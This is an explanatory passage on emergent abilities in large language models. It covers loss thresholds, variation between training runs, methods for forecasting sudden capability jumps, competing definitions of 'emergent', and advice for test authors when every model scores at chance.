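The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In Du and colleagues' experiments, scores began to climb at the threshold, but they climbed gradually. Developers who had trained only one model on each side of the threshold would have seen a sudden jump. *Mirage* is right that smooth progress can look sudden, particularly on long arithmetic answers. It doesn't explain why models make no measurable progress on MMLU questions for so long and then start to improve.

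A threshold in loss also helps to explain why thresholds in size keep moving. With a fixed amount of training text, Du and colleagues use the formula

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^a

where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and N₀ and a are positive constants. Suppose that L∞ is 1.7, and that the second term is 1.0 for a model with 1 billion parameters and halves with each tenfold increase in size. The loss reaches 2.2 at 10 billion parameters. If better training brings L∞ down to 1.5, the second term needs to fall only to 0.7, and a model with about 3.3 billion parameters will cross the same threshold.

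### Skills and examples

None of this explains why there should be a threshold. Wei and colleagues suggest that a problem with many steps may need a network with at least as many layers as steps. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss another idea, from Eric Michaud and colleagues, that models learn separate small skills and that larger models learn more of them. If a task needs five such skills, a model's score may stay at chance until it has learned all five, even though it was making progress before then.

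Sheng Lu and colleagues argued in 2023 that many supposed emergent abilities are really one ability, learning from the examples in a prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) summarises their view as being that language abilities result from this kind of learning and aren't emergent in themselves. On this account, a larger GPT-3 got better at inferring the task from a few examples, rather than acquiring arithmetic and a dozen other skills separately.

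This would leave fewer surprises to explain, and it predicts that the abilities should mostly vanish when the prompt has no examples and the model hasn't been trained to follow instructions. But it doesn't help much with designing a test. GPT-3 began to do three-digit arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, but at 175 billion it still scored at chance on WiC with an example in the prompt. A single general ability can't explain that difference unless something about the tasks also matters, and a test author would still have to predict when models will be able to use the examples for a particular task.

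### Lucky and unlucky training runs

Most graphs of emergence show one model at each size because large models are expensive to train. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 very small models at each size on addition. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets their starting values and the order of the training examples. The training problems had up to 35 digits, and the test problems had 40.

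At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A graph with one model per size could show either a sudden jump or steady improvement, depending on the seed.

For example, suppose the chance of a successful training run is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. Successful models score 90% and the others score zero. The average score over many runs rises evenly from 9% to 81%. Someone who trains a single model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing one clean jump from 0% to 90%, and the jump could come between any two neighbouring sizes.

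Zhao and colleagues found real thresholds too. No single-layer model learned to add the longer numbers, however wide it was. Once models had three layers, some runs suddenly began to succeed, but most did not until the models were even larger. The smallest size at which a model can learn a task may therefore be well below the size at which a typical model does.

To test this on real language models, the researchers made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced part of each copy's top layers with random values, and retrained the copies on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero on MMLU and the others scored 25% or more. Copies of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B all scored around chance or better. The smaller copies still split into two groups when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the scoring rule hadn't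 caused the split.

But the copies that scored near zero had failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the split mostly reflects whether a copy learned that format. Retraining part of a model also only approximates training it from scratch. The results are good evidence that chance can decide whether a small model acquires an ability, but nobody knows how much of the jump in a model like GPT-3 was due to chance. In a counting task, random variation made the average score fall with model size over some ranges, while the successful models kept improving. This might explain some of the trends that reversed after the Inverse Scaling Prize.

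Sudden changes also occur within a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites similar findings from four other studies. It concludes that scoring rules explain some reported jumps but not all, and that researchers still can't say which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanism. These findings are evidence that models can learn abruptly, but they don't by themselves show that fully trained models of increasing size will differ abruptly, since the models may all have made the change at different times during training.

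### Predicting a jump

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when an ability would appear using only models that still scored at or near chance. They used fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model beats chance at a smaller scale than a model that gets only a few examples in its prompt, and more fine-tuning examples lower that scale further.

1. Take a series of saved versions from the training of one small model, and fine-tune each on different numbers of examples.
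2. For each number of examples D, estimate E, the training loss at which scores leave chance, and fit the curve E(D) = k(log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants to be estimated.
3. Follow the curve back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, and read off the predicted threshold.

They used an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion parameters to predict the thresholds of larger OpenLLaMA models on four benchmarks. All four predictions were close. To see how early they could have made these predictions, they repeated them using less and less of the small model's training. On MMLU and GSM8K, the method worked with models trained using as little as about a quarter of the computation used by the first model to beat chance. On a test of grammar and one of common sense, it needed models trained with about half.

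These thresholds were already known, and Snell and colleagues compared versions of their formula on the same four benchmarks, so the method may do worse on a new task. They made one prediction without knowing the answer, for APPS, a difficult programming test on which no version of LLaMA 2 solved more than 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that the family would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion.

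A fourfold lead in computation is also small compared with the gaps between models. PaLM's largest version, for example, used about eight times as much as GPT-3. Even if the method had worked as well on WiC as on MMLU, someone applying it to GPT-3 in 2020 might not have foreseen PaLM's success on WiC.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, survey several other approaches. One, PassUntil, has a model attempt a problem repeatedly until it succeeds, which can reveal a success rate far below 1%. This suits programming or long arithmetic, where a lucky guess is very unlikely, but is little use on a four-option test, where random guessing succeeds about a quarter of the time. Another approach predicts a future model's loss from its computation, then its score from the loss. Berti and colleagues warn that the link between loss and ability, on which this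 approach depends, can break down completely when the test differs too much from the training data.

Variation across random seeds also makes forecasting harder. Zhao and colleagues conclude that forecasters need to predict both the probability that a training run will succeed and the score it will get if it does. A forecast that gives only an expected score of 45% could mean that the next model will get about 45%, or that it's equally likely to get 90% or 0%.

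### What "emergent" means

Part of the dispute comes from researchers using the word "emergent" for different things. Under the usual definition, from Wei and colleagues, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and it can't be predicted from them. These conditions are separate, because Snell and colleagues showed that an ability can be absent in every small model and still be predictable. Du and colleagues keep the first condition but replace size with training loss, so a small model with enough training counts as advanced.

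In physics, the word "emergent" is older and has a different meaning. Philip Anderson argued in 1972 that large collections of particles have properties that nobody can understand by extrapolating from a few particles. The physicist Ross McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines an emergent property as one that the whole has and its parts lack, such as the shininess of a piece of gold, which a single gold atom doesn't have. He adds that nobody has established whether unpredictability or sudden change is necessary or sufficient for emergence. By his definition, all of a language model's abilities are emergent, including those that improve smoothly, since no single parameter can add or translate.

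In 2025, David Krakauer and colleagues proposed a stricter standard for emergence, which Berti and colleagues adopt. Under this standard, an ability is emergent only if the network has organised itself so that a much simpler description of its internal workings is enough to predict what it does. Benchmark scores can't establish this, and Berti and colleagues note that researchers haven't checked most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list this way.

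Four-digit addition in the GPT-3 family shows how the answer changes with the definition.

| Definition of an emergent ability | Is four-digit addition emergent? |
|---|---|
| Absent in smaller models | Apparently on a short test, but not on a longer one |
| Unpredictable from smaller models | Under exact match perhaps, but not when counting wrong tokens |
| Present in the whole but not in its parts | Yes, like everything else the model can do |
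| Explained by a simple internal mechanism | Unknown without looking inside the model |

Much of the dispute about arithmetic is therefore about terminology. Wei and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues both found that small models improve in ways that exact-match scores don't show. Wei's group still called the abilities emergent because useful performance appeared only in large models, while Schaeffer's group called them a mirage because the underlying improvement was smooth. Exact match is the more relevant measure for someone who needs correct sums, but counting correct digits is more useful for forecasting how the next model will perform.

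Other disagreements are about facts that need to be measured. They include whether the probability of the right answer on MMLU stays flat before it rises, whether repeated training runs fall into two groups, and how far ahead anyone can predict a jump, whichever definition they prefer.

### When every model scores at chance

When every current model fails a task, the test author should first check that the scores really are at chance. Four of the five models tested on FrontierMath Erdős solved none of its 68 problems, but a model that solves 4% of such problems would still have about a 6% chance of scoring zero. On a two-option test with 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 55% will often score 50% or less. Errors in the answer key can also lower scores.

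The author can then look for an ability that the score conceals. Asking for a chain of thought may reveal it, and so may accepting answers in other formats, since some of Zhao's models scored zero only because they didn't answer in the required way. It also helps to count the correct parts of long answers and, for multiple-choice questions, to measure the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong options. If that gap widens as models grow, they are making progress that doesn't yet show up in their accuracy.

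Fine-tuning gives the best clue to how close a sudden gain might be. If fine-tuning on a few hundred examples raises a model's score above chance, ordinary prompting may work in models trained with two to four times as much computation, judging by Snell and colleagues' results on four benchmarks. If fine-tuning doesn't help, the ability is probably further away, but nobody can say how far. A model may also lack the ability because of random variation in training, so it's worth testing several models of similar size.

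Chance-level scores at every model size tested don't show whether a larger model will solve the task. In 2022, no model beat chance on 8 of BIG-Bench's 13 visual reasoning tasks, which Wei and colleagues attributed to language models not being designed for visual reasoning. That explanation seems plausible, but so did the one for GPT-3's failure on WiC before a larger model beat chance on that task.

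Because scores can rise suddenly as models grow, chance-level scores on a dangerous task are weak evidence of safety. It helps to add easier versions of the task that some models can already do. According to Snell and colleagues, once models score above chance, OpenAI has been able to predict the performance of a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation. Their own method, which starts from models at chance, could predict results for models trained with about four times as much.
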